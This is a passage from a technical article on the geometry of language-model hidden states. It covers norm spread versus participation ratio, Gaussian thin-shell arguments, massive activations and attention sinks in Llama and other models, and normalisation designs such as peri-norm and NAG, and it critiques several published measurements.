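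$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2\right)\le 8d$$

They report that GPT-5.6 Pro produced the initial proof, which they checked, revised and rewrote. Independent coordinates with a centred exponential distribution reach the bound exactly, and their norm spread at d = 4,096 is about 0.022, only twice the Gaussian value.

These theorems are hard to apply to hidden states because they require equal variance in every direction. A zero-mean Gaussian that varies along only one direction is log-concave but has a norm spread of 0.76, so log-concavity alone doesn't ensure similar lengths. Rescaling the principal components can give almost any set of vectors an identity covariance, but it also changes their lengths, so the theorem then describes the rescaled vectors instead of the model's. It's also doubtful that hidden states are log-concave, since they wouldn't be if they formed separate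 clusters for different tokens or topics.

### The general Gaussian case

For Gaussian vectors, we can drop the requirement of equal variances and also allow any mean. Let **m** be the mean vector and C the covariance matrix, with variances λ_i along its principal components. Along component i, the vector has the coordinate m_i + √λ_i g_i, where g_i is a standard Gaussian variable. Squaring it gives

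$$m_i^2+2m_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,g_i+\lambda_i g_i^2$$

The expected value is m_i² + λ_i. The middle term has variance 4m_i²λ_i and the last has variance 2λ_i², and the two are uncorrelated because g_i³ averages zero. Different components of a Gaussian are independent, so their contributions add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\,C,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\left(\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2\right)=2\,\mathrm{tr}\,C^2+4\,\mathbf{m}^\top C\,\mathbf{m}$$

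If the mean is zero, the relative standard deviation of the squared length is √(2 tr C²)/tr C, which equals √(2/PR). Halving it gives the norm spread:

$$\text{norm spread}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{PR}}}$$

The earlier value of 1/√(2d) is the special case where all d variances are equal. The formula is an approximation for small spreads, but it is surprisingly accurate. For four equal variances it gives 0.35, and the exact value is 0.36.

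A nonzero mean changes the result in a way that depends on its direction. As before, let s be the mean vector's share of the average squared length. Let q be the share of the total variance that lies along the direction of the mean. Then

$$\text{norm spread}\approx\sqrt{\frac{(1-s)^2}{2\,\mathrm{PR}}+s(1-s)\,q}$$

where PR is the centred version. When the mean is at right angles to all the variance, q is zero and the spread shrinks to (1 − s)/√(2·PR). Pythagoras' theorem explains why. Moving the tip of a vector of length 10 sideways by 1 changes its length to 10.05, while moving it outwards by 1 changes its length to 11. If the vectors all share a long component and differ only at right angles to it, they can differ in many ways and still have nearly the same length.

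With a PR of 4, for example, a mean that accounts for 90% of the average squared length reduces the spread from 0.35 to 0.035. A centred Gaussian would need a PR of 400 to have a spread that small. If the same mean instead lay along one of the four directions of variance, q would be 0.25 and the spread would be 0.15.

The relation looks simpler in terms of the uncentred PR:

$$\text{norm spread}\approx\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{uncentred}}}-s^2\right)}$$

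The direction of the mean no longer appears in the formula, because the uncentred PR already accounts for it. For Gaussian vectors, the spread, the uncentred PR and the mean's share must together satisfy this formula, so measuring all three is a quick way to test whether a Gaussian fits.

### Why neither number fixes the other

Without the Gaussian assumption, neither statistic determines the other, even when the mean is zero. For example, points spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin all have the same length, so their norm spread is zero. Their two coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, so their PR is 2. The Gaussian formula predicts a norm spread of 0.5 for that PR.

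The following identity, which holds for any distribution with finite fourth moments, accounts for the difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2\right)=\sum_i\sum_j\mathrm{Cov}\left(x_i^2,\,x_j^2\right)$$

The norm spread depends on how the *squares* of the coordinates vary together, whereas the PR depends on the variances and correlations of the coordinates themselves. On a circle of radius 1, each squared coordinate has a variance of 1/8, but when one rises the other falls by the same amount. The two covariance terms of −1/8 therefore cancel the two variances, and the length is constant. In the coin-toss example, all the squares rise and fall together, so their covariances are positive and make the shell very thick.

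| Vectors | PR | Norm spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 4,096 equal variances, zero mean | 4,096 | 0.011 |
| The same, with a random half of the vectors doubled | 4,096 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian, 123 equal variances, zero mean | 123 | 0.064 |
| Gaussian, 4 equal variances, zero mean | 4 | 0.36 |
| The same, plus an orthogonal mean with 90% of the squared length | 4 | 0.035 |
| Circle centred on the origin | 2 | 0 |

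A norm spread of about 0.03 is therefore compatible with almost any participation ratio. We can use it to learn something about dimension only if we also know the mean and have some reason to think the distribution is close to Gaussian.

### Llama 2 on web text

Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, published both statistics for the same vectors. They were designing a way to conceal hidden states from an untrusted graphics processor and wanted to know what structure an attacker could exploit. They ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, and recorded about 10 million vectors from its tenth layer.

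Of these vectors, 16.4% were duplicates. Most of them came from the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, and without these the duplication rate was 0.148%. The most common remaining duplicates included "The" and "A", presumably from texts that open with the same word. Belikov and Fedotov then measured 3.5 million filtered, unique vectors:

- The mean norm was 24.18 and the standard deviation 0.954, a norm spread of 0.039.
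- The PR was 123.16, out of 4,096 coordinates.

Gaussian vectors don't spread uniformly through a 4,096-dimensional space, so the lack of uniform spread doesn't support Belikov and Fedotov's description of the narrow shell as "informative non-Gaussian structure". A Gaussian with equal variance in all 4,096 directions has a norm spread of 0.011, and the shell they found is about 3.6 times as thick. They add that the shell fits earlier findings that language models' representations are anisotropic, but anisotropy is a separate property, and a Gaussian can have it too if its variances are unequal or its mean is large.

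A thin shell can even be a sign that vectors look Gaussian. Klartag and Lehec cite a classical result, going back to Sudakov and to Diaconis and Freedman, that vectors with mean zero and identity covariance lie in a thin shell exactly when their projections onto typical directions are nearly Gaussian. Roughly, projecting a vector of length r onto a randomly chosen direction gives a nearly Gaussian number with standard deviation r/√d. Vectors of about the same length therefore have projections that together form a single bell curve, while widely varying lengths, as in the coin-toss example, produce a mixture of narrow and wide bell curves, which is not Gaussian. Hidden states don't have an identity covariance, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it does show that a thin shell does not in general imply non-Gaussian structure.

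A better argument compares the norm spread with the PR. A centred Gaussian with a PR of 123.16 has a spread of 0.064, well above the measured 0.039, and with 3.5 million vectors this gap is too large to be sampling noise. A centred Gaussian would need a PR of about 320 to have a spread that small. So the vectors do not follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin.

The hidden states could still be Gaussian around a point other than the origin. The required size of the mean depends on whether the reported PR is centred, which Belikov and Fedotov don't specify. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which normally subtracts the mean. If the PR is centred, the mean would have to account for at least 38% of the average squared length, which corresponds to a mean vector about 15 units long, and more if some of the variance lay along the mean. If the PR is uncentred, about 7% would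 be enough. Neither figure is implausible, so the published numbers don't settle whether the distribution is Gaussian. Measuring the mean would largely settle it, as would subtracting the mean and checking whether the spread of the remaining lengths is close to 1/√(2·PR).

They also conclude from a PR of 123 that the hidden states effectively lie on a low-dimensional manifold, with about 1/33 as many dimensions as the full space. The PR doesn't establish that, just as a PR of 48 doesn't mean 48 dimensions.

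### Before or after RMSNorm?

Belikov and Fedotov also don't say whether the vectors they measured, which they call embeddings extracted from the tenth layer, came from the residual stream or from the normalised copy that the layer's attention block reads. Either is possible. Their method disguises the matrix that is the input to the query, key and value projections, which in Llama 2 is the normalised copy, but "hidden states" more often means the residual stream.

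Without the learned gain, RMSNorm would have given every vector a length of 64, with practically no spread. The measured length is 24.18, so if the vectors are normalised copies, they must include the gain. The gains would then have a root mean square of about 0.38, weighted by how much of each vector's squared length lies in each coordinate. Llama 2's weights are public, so anyone could check whether that layer's gains fit this value.

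The choice changes what the 0.039 means. If the vectors come from the residual stream, it describes lengths that the model doesn't directly constrain, and comparing them with a Gaussian makes sense. If they are normalised copies, they lie on an ellipsoid by construction, and their lengths differ only because of the gain. Belikov and Fedotov would then be right that the vectors aren't exactly Gaussian, but this would follow from the RMSNorm formula, whatever the text or weights. The formula would also impose just one constraint on the 4,096 coordinates.

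### Seven models on short questions

The other set of measurements comes from Guda's study of eighteen models, where the mismatch between the two statistics is much larger. The models belong to the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Ten are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further to follow instructions, and eight are base models without this training. Guda recorded the last-token state at each layer for three sets of prompts:

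- The constrained set has 224 prompts, made from 14 questions on arithmetic, logic, facts and language. Each question appears in 16 versions that differ in wording, in how they restrict the answer, in output format and in whether irrelevant text comes first. Most have a yes/no or true/false answer, and three are multiple-choice.
- The open-ended set has 96 opening lines for stories, eight in each of 12 categories, such as "The grief hit her suddenly in the middle of the grocery store."
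- The diverse set has 84 prompts in eight kinds of text, including several languages, computer code and formal mathematics.

Guda checked for a thin shell by measuring the norm spread at each layer of seven models on 40 prompts from the constrained set, then averaging over the layers. Guda calls the seven a subset of the eighteen, but the smallest, Gemma 2B, isn't on the list. The table gives the measured spreads beside the value for an isotropic Gaussian, 1/√(2d). The last column gives the smallest share of the squared length that a common mean would need to produce the measured spread if the vectors were Gaussian with a PR of 4.

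| Model | d | Norm spread | Isotropic Gaussian | Ratio | Mean's share if PR = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2,304 | 0.036 | 0.0147 | 2.4 | 90% |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.032 | 0.0110 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Llama 8B, base | 4,096 | 0.025 | 0.0110 | 2.3 | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.0110 | 2.8 | 91% |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 0.027 | 0.0104 | 2.6 | 92% |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 0.023 | 0.0099 | 2.3 | 93% |
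| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 0.025 | 0.0078 | 3.2 | 93% |

The shells are thin, which Guda attributes to the thin-shell theorem. Guda notes that the spreads are within about three times the isotropic value and shrink with model width roughly as the theorem predicts. A power law fitted to the instruction-tuned models, excluding Llama 70B, gave an exponent of −0.50 ± 0.18, compared with the theorem's −0.5. Llama 70B's ratio was above Guda's limit of 3, which Guda attributes to running the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

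The fit is much weaker than the match between the fitted exponent (−0.50) and the predicted one (−0.5) suggests. It rests on at most five models, four of which have widths between 4,096 and 5,120. Refitting the rounded spreads in the table gives an exponent of −0.47 for the five models, −1.4 if Gemma 2B is dropped, and −0.34 if Llama 70B is added. Each spread also comes from only 40 prompts, which alone makes it uncertain by about 11%. The data are consistent with many exponents, including the predicted one.

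The more serious problem is that the theorem requires independent coordinates, a condition Guda's statement of it leaves out. If these hidden states had thousands of independent coordinates with similar variances, their PR would be in the thousands, although a sample of 224 prompts would give a measured value of about 210. Guda's value for the constrained set, excluding the readout direction, was only about 4. A centred Gaussian with a PR of 4 has a norm spread of about 0.35, 10 to 15 times what Guda measured. Including the readout direction might change the PR somewhat, but a centred Gaussian would need a PR between about 390 and 950 to have shells this thin.

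A large shared mean would explain both numbers, and these prompts are very likely to produce one. Guda recorded every vector at the last token, and the published examples from the constrained set all end with the words "Final answer:". The model is therefore processing the same token after the same instruction, and is about to give the same kind of one-word reply. Most of the hidden state can be common to all the prompts, with only a small part varying between questions. In a post about the study, Guda adds that paraphrases, clutter and changes of format barely altered the spectrum of variances, while including more questions that differed in substance widened it considerably. Many of the prompts in this set thus produce nearly the same vector, and nearly identical vectors have similar lengths in any number of dimensions.

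Guda also argues that massive activations, which are coordinates with extremely large values, don't affect the account because they stay roughly constant across inputs and so add little variance. But a large constant coordinate makes the mean vector large. This lengthens every vector, which reduces the relative differences in length without changing the PR of the variation around the mean.

This explanation is easy to check. If a shared mean holds at least 90% of the squared length, the average cosine similarity between the raw hidden states of different prompts should be at least about 0.9. A much lower value would suggest a case closer to the circle, where the vectors differ widely in direction but dependence between coordinates keeps their lengths equal. The shared mean should hold much less of the squared length in Belikov and Fedotov's vectors, since they come from all positions in varied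 web text. The 38% share calculated from a centred PR fits that expectation, although the model and layer also differ.

Guda concludes from the thin shell that variation in the residual stream has about d − 1 degrees of freedom, because the vectors can change direction but hardly change length. Fixing the length removes one of the d degrees of freedom, but it doesn't determine how many of the other d − 1 the vectors use.

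## How do the lengths of hidden states vary inside real models?

The lengths of hidden states can vary across layers, across token positions within a layer, and across inputs at the same position and layer. In pre-norm models, lengths often grow several-fold with depth, and in the middle layers a few tokens can have hidden states more than a hundred times as long as the rest. At a fixed position and layer, however, lengths may differ by only a few percent between inputs.

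A thin shell in one of these comparisons therefore isn't evidence of one in the others. Suppose lengths average 100 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 3, and 800 at a later layer, with a standard deviation of 24. Each layer has a norm spread of 0.03, but the two layers together have a norm spread of 0.78.

Guda measured how much lengths spread across prompts at the last token in each layer, and then averaged the spreads. Belikov and Fedotov pooled many positions from many web pages at a single layer. Neither result shows how lengths change with depth, and Guda's doesn't show how they differ between positions.

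### Growth from layer to layer

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer pre-norm model that OpenAI released in 2019, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. This is measured over dozens of prompts and excludes the first position, which behaves differently. Most other open models also have long stretches of roughly exponential growth. Lengths grow even faster in the smallest GPT-2 models but decrease in some models from the research group EleutherAI, so the pre-norm design doesn't guarantee growth.

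The growth in GPT-2 XL has two possible explanations. Later blocks may have larger weights, and so produce longer outputs from any input of standard size. Alternatively, the normalised copy may change with depth in a way that lengthens the outputs, for example by combining more features. When the feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 43 receive random vectors of standard size, their outputs grow from layer to layer at about the observed rate. The matrices that determine what attention writes to the stream also grow at about the right rate. Both results support the first explanation, larger weights. However, random vectors are an imperfect substitute for hidden states, because they activate about four times as many neurons as hidden states do and produce much longer outputs.

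Larger outputs may be useful because blocks can't easily erase information from the stream. To erase a vector, a block must add its exact negative, but the block receives only a normalised copy of the hidden state, which lacks the original length. It is easier to add a longer vector that outweighs the old information.

Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should discourage this growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that the extra length comes from the learned gain in each block's input normalisation. Developers often exempt gains from weight decay, so a block can produce longer outputs without increasing the penalty.

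Exponential growth with depth seems to develop during training. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked models with 1.5 billion parameters over their first 6.3 billion training tokens. In the pre-norm model, the variance of the hidden states rose linearly with depth before training and exponentially afterwards. In the post-norm model, it stayed roughly constant.

### Why a longer vector turns less

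Before training, the stream's squared length grows linearly with depth because independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. If the stream starts with length 1 and every block adds an independent vector of length 1, its length is about √ℓ when it reaches block ℓ.

Suppose a block adds an output of length a to a stream of length r, and let φ be the angle between them. The stream then turns by an angle θ given by

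$$\tan\theta=\frac{a\sin\varphi}{r+a\cos\varphi}$$

If a block's output has length a and is at right angles to a stream of length r, the tangent of the angle by which it turns the stream is a/r. An output shorter than the stream can turn it by at most arcsin(a/r), whatever the output's direction. The table compares blocks whose outputs all have length 1 with blocks whose outputs are always 30% as long as the stream. In both cases, the outputs are at right angles to the stream.

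| Block | Turn with outputs of length 1 | Turn with outputs 30% as long as the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 17° |
| 10 | 18° | 17° |
| 100 | 5.7° | 17° |

In the last column, the stream grows by about 4.5% per block, the rate seen per layer in GPT-2 XL, and every block turns it by the same angle. Growth alone therefore doesn't make later blocks turn the stream less. A block turns the stream less if its output hasn't grown in proportion to the stream, or if the output points mostly along the stream. An output parallel to the stream and only 4.5% as long would produce the same growth without turning it. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs are too short to produce the observed growth if they point at right angles to the stream, so they must point partly along it.

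### Do longer streams make late layers useless?

Late layers change the direction of the hidden state less in several pre-norm models. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between hidden states at different layers for 256,000 tokens of web text. They divided each angle by 180° to get a distance, so a right angle counts as 0.5. The distances fell below 0.2 after the 18th layer in DeepSeek-7B and approached zero over the last third of Llama 2 13B. A distance of 0.2 is 36°, which is still a sizable turn, but a distance near zero means that the direction hardly changes.

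Sun, Song and colleagues also removed one layer at a time, without retraining, and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. Removing a late layer usually hurt the pre-norm models little. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model tested on a different task, the late layers mattered most. To rule out other differences between the models, they trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where the normalisation was, and found the same contrast.

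They attribute the weak late layers to the variance of the pre-norm stream, which they say grows exponentially with depth. Their formula implies slower growth. It multiplies the variance σ² by 1 + 1/σ at each layer, which adds σ to the variance and therefore about ½ to σ. So σ grows linearly with depth, and the variance grows quadratically. This fits the bounds they prove (at least linear and at most exponential), but not the exponential growth in their abstract. The difference matters because exponential growth requires layer outputs that lengthen in proportion to the stream, and such outputs can keep changing its direction unless they point along it.

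Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised copy at layer ℓ by √ℓ. They report that it improved training at every size from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. The geometry doesn't explain why. If outputs shrank in proportion to inputs and the weights stayed the same, the output of block 100 in the table would be a tenth as long and the stream about a quarter as long, so the block would turn the stream by 2.3° instead of 5.7°. Training could compensate with larger weights, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers and didn't improve the use of later ones.

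Findings also differ on whether deeper models use a smaller share of their layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that the share fell with depth in experiments with fixed width, while the variance at the last layer rose. But Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that the share stayed stable across Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Those models differ in width as well as depth, which may explain the disagreement. Where normalisation is placed affects how much late layers contribute, but it changes the gradients during training as well as the lengths of hidden states, so comparing placements doesn't show that length is the cause.

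### A few tokens with enormous vectors

Lengths can differ far more between token positions than between layers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single coordinates with magnitudes thousands of times the median in the same hidden states. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Usually fewer than ten values among tens of millions are massive activations, and they occur in a few fixed coordinates, at a few kinds of token.

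| Model | Median magnitude | Two largest magnitudes | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 2,622 and 1,547 | 1415, 2533 | the first token, and the first full stop or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.4 | 1,264 and 781 | 2100, 4743 | the first token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 7,100 and 5,296 | 2070, 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

In Llama 2 70B, they can exceed 15,000.

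These values almost entirely determine the vector's length. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values after those in the table are 802 and 477. Their ratio is almost the same as that of the first two, which suggests that each pair comes from a single token. If so, the two tokens have lengths of about 3,044 and 933. By comparison, a Gaussian vector with 4,096 coordinates and a median magnitude of 0.2 has a length of about 19.

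In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, two vectors of this size would raise the norm spread to about 2.5, even if all the others had the same length. They would also account for about 87% of the total squared length, so an average of the squared length or variance over all tokens may mostly reflect these two. They can also greatly lower the participation ratio.

This also helps answer whether Belikov and Fedotov measured the residual stream or its normalised copy, which they left open. Their vectors came from the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B, which has massive activations, yet the standard deviation of the lengths was only 0.954. A single vector of length 3,044 among their 3.5 million would have raised it to at least 1.6, and so would about a dozen of length 933. So either their filtering removed nearly every such token, or they measured normalised copies.

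Even ordinary tokens don't always lie in a thin shell. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) sorted hidden states by direction into 32,000 groups per layer, using pre-norm models with 900 million parameters. Within a group, the 10th percentile of length was 19% to 28% below the average and the 90th percentile was 21% to 30% above it, depending on the model. If the lengths were roughly Gaussian, the norm spread within a group would be 0.16 to 0.22, at least four times what Belikov and Fedotov found. Differences between groups would add to this spread.

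### The same position with different inputs

Massive activations vary little between inputs. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. In Llama 2 13B, the figure was 1.1%. Two coordinates account for nearly all of the hidden state's length at the first token of Llama 2 13B, so the norm spread there is about 0.01.

These vectors have about the same norm spread as an isotropic Gaussian with 5,120 coordinates, even though they are nearly identical to one another and two coordinates dominate them.

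Massive activations are unlikely to explain Guda's thin shells, however. Guda's published examples end in a colon, and massive activations mostly occur at other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. They found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these coordinates had massive activations. If a few large coordinates lengthen the mean vector at Guda's last tokens, they are more likely to be outlier features.

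### How massive activations form and disappear

Massive activations typically appear within one or two early layers, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network, and disappear near the end. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to individual blocks. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds the large values, and the feed-forward block of layer 31 cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. They barely change between those layers because the other blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates.

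A feed-forward block can produce such large values because it multiplies two functions of its input. Llama's version computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h})\odot W_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h}\right)$$

where **h** is the normalised copy. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that at the tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, it changed little. Without SiLU, every output coordinate is a quadratic function of **h**. For the few coordinates with massive activations, a single direction **s** dominates that function, and it is nearly the same direction for all of them:

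$$\text{output}_k\approx\lambda_k(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{h})^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

Here λ_k is a constant for coordinate k and θ is the angle between **s** and **h**. Because the cosine is squared, an input with a cosine of 0.5 produces an output 100 times as large as one with a cosine of 0.05. The shared direction also explains why the affected coordinates become large together and stay in nearly fixed ratios to one another.

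The first token lines up with **s** because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always 1, so each early attention block applies a fixed linear map to it regardless of the text that follows. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

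Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They found that the approximation without SiLU was reasonable in only one of the six models they examined. They propose instead that one coordinate of the block's input acts as a trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other coordinate of that vector was below 2 in magnitude.

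To test the idea, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value to a chosen coordinate. Massive activations appeared when that coordinate was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. They also proved that, even with SiLU, the output grows with the square of the trigger coordinate once that coordinate is large enough. In that range, SiLU only determines which neurons contribute, and in this model one neuron dominates.

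Their objection therefore changes only the explanation of how the quadratic growth arises. A single trigger coordinate is also a special case of the direction **s**, where **s** lies along a coordinate axis. Both explanations cover how trained weights produce massive activations, but not why training leads to such weights.

### Attention sinks and what removal does

Tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention from many later positions regardless of the sinks' meaning. RMSNorm helps explain the connection. Before applying the gain, it turns the two large values at the first token of Llama 2 7B into about 55 and −33, and nearly all the others into values close to zero. The hidden state at the full stop or newline is less than a third as long, but RMSNorm turns it into almost exactly the same vector. The attention block therefore computes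 almost the same key for both tokens in any text, and the model can learn to make other tokens attend to that key.

In the stream itself, the hidden states of these two tokens still have lengths of about 3,044 and 933, compared with about 19 for an ordinary token, although the normalised copies of all three have length 64.

A model can depend heavily on these few values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, became infinite, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did not hurt performance. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts had almost no effect, so performance depends on their size but hardly on their variation. They work like a constant term,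 because the sinks add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position.

Such a constant may be useful because softmax forces attention weights to sum to one, even when a head has nothing relevant to retrieve. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, massive activations disappeared and the model performed just as well.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

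| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Normalisation of each block's output as well | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention channel, computed from the current state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Standard pre-norm, with the loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

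The 2024 study treated massive activations as the cause of attention sinks. These experiments show that sinks can form with much smaller activations, and that activations can become ten times larger while sinks become rarer. Neither sinks nor massive activations seem necessary for good predictions, although an existing model that relies on massive activations can fail without them.

### Architectures that control the length

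The simplest way to keep hidden states at a fixed length is to normalise the residual stream itself, as post-norm designs do. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* mentions the normalised transformer of Loshchilov and colleagues as a recent example.

Peri-norm instead limits what each block adds:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{x}+\mathrm{Norm}\left(F(\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{x}))\right)$$

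If layer outputs are nearly at right angles to the residual stream, each adds about the same amount to the stream's squared length, so the length grows roughly as the square root of depth. Kim and colleagues trained post-norm, pre-norm and peri-norm models on 30 billion tokens, with five random seeds each. At 1.5 billion parameters, peri-norm averaged 56.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for pre-norm and 45.5% for post-norm.

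But late blocks can still lose influence when the growth is limited. If the block outputs have equal length and are at right angles to the stream, each block turns the stream less than the one before, as in the middle column of the earlier table. The learned gain on each output could counteract this by growing with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling both got worse beyond 96 layers, while post-norm training failed from 192 layers. Pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers and was worse at 512. These results favour pre-norm over peri-norm for very deep models, whereas Kim and colleagues found the reverse at ordinary depths.

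Figliolia and Millidge make each block's effect independent of the stream's length. Their norm-agnostic network, NAG, stores the direction and the length separately. The direction is a vector **r** scaled to length √d, and the length is a single number, which the network stores as its logarithm s. Each block updates them as follows:

1. The block computes an output from **r** alone.
2. The network subtracts the average of the output's coordinates, removes the part that points along **r**, and rescales what remains to length √d. Call the result **u**.
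3. It multiplies **u** by αm, where α is a learned number for that block and m is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on **r**.
4. It adds the result to **r**, rescales the sum to length √d, and records the increase in length in s.

In symbols,

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{new}}=\frac{\mathbf{r}+\alpha m\,\mathbf{u}}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2m^2}},\qquad s_{\text{new}}=s+\tfrac12\ln\left(1+\alpha^2m^2\right)$$

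Because **u** is at right angles to **r**, the block turns the stream by exactly arctan(αm), whatever the stream's length. The recorded length can still grow, but no block takes it as input. The network uses it only at the end, to scale the scores of the possible next tokens, which makes the prediction more or less confident.

Removing the part along **r** was essential. Figliolia and Millidge first tried only multiplying each output by the stream's current length. Early in training, the outputs pointed largely along the stream, so every block lengthened it by a similar factor. The stream's length therefore grew exponentially from block to block, which made training unstable.

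The experiments compared NAG with a pre-norm baseline at five depths from 18 to 40 layers. Every model had 900 million parameters, 150 million active for any one token, and was trained on 50 billion tokens. NAG had a lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage was largest in the deepest models. NAG raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

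The lengths and angles changed as intended. In the 18-layer model, the stream was about 120 times shorter than in the baseline. The total turning grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but levelled off in the baseline. In the 22-layer model, attention sinks were also much weaker. NAG's number m may explain this, because it lets the network suppress an attention block's output without directing attention to a sink. The loss was lower than the baseline's, but this could come partly from this gating and not only from making the blocks independent of length.

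## How many dimensions do hidden states occupy at each layer?

The number of dimensions measured at a layer depends on the text, the token positions, the statistic, and how researchers treat unusually long vectors. In the same ten models, the average participation ratio (PR) is more than three times as high for story openings as for short questions. Studies also disagree about how the number changes with depth. Some find that it rises through the early layers, while others find that it collapses early and recovers only near the end. A few very long vectors can explain much of this disagreement.

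### The published measurements

Three studies track the number of dimensions from layer to layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) computes the effective rank of hidden states in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimates intrinsic dimension in 28 open models as they answer multiple-choice questions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measures the entropy of the spectrum within single prompts. The table lists their results alongside the participation ratios from Guda's prompts and from Belikov and Fedotov's web text.

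| Source | Models and layers | Tokens | Preparation | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belikov and Fedotov | Llama 2 7B, layer 10 | 3.5 million unique tokens of web text | centring not specified | PR | 123 |
| Guda | ten instruction-tuned models, mean of five depths | last token of 224 constrained prompts | centred, readout direction removed, leading components only | PR | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.0) |
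| Guda | eight base models, mean of five depths | the same | the same | PR | 2.9 to 7.2 |
| Guda | the ten instruction-tuned models, mean of five depths | last token of 96 story openings | the same | PR | 13.6 (5.9 to 23.4) |
| Guda | the same ten, one layer at about 70% depth | last token of story openings | centred, readout direction removed, all components | PR | 22.4 |
| Lombardo and colleagues | eight models, every layer | 16 million tokens of mixed text | centring and first tokens not specified in the main text | effective rank | rises over roughly the first fifth of the layers, then levels off |
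| Joshi and colleagues | 28 models, every layer | last token of multiple-choice prompts | distances between neighbours | intrinsic dimension | rises, peaks and falls |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | six models, middle layers | every token of one maths problem at a time | not centred, first token included | entropy of the spectrum | below 0.5 |

We can't directly compare values of different statistics, because the same vectors can have a PR of 20 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. Even among the PRs, the gap between 123 and 4 combines differences in model, layer, preparation and text. The second and fourth rows are the only pair that differs in text alone.

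### How the prompts set the count

The participation ratio was higher for story openings than for constrained prompts in all ten models, but the size of the increase varied a lot. The ratio rose from 3.8 to 5.9 in Gemma 27B and from 2.3 to 17.5 in GPT-OSS 20B.

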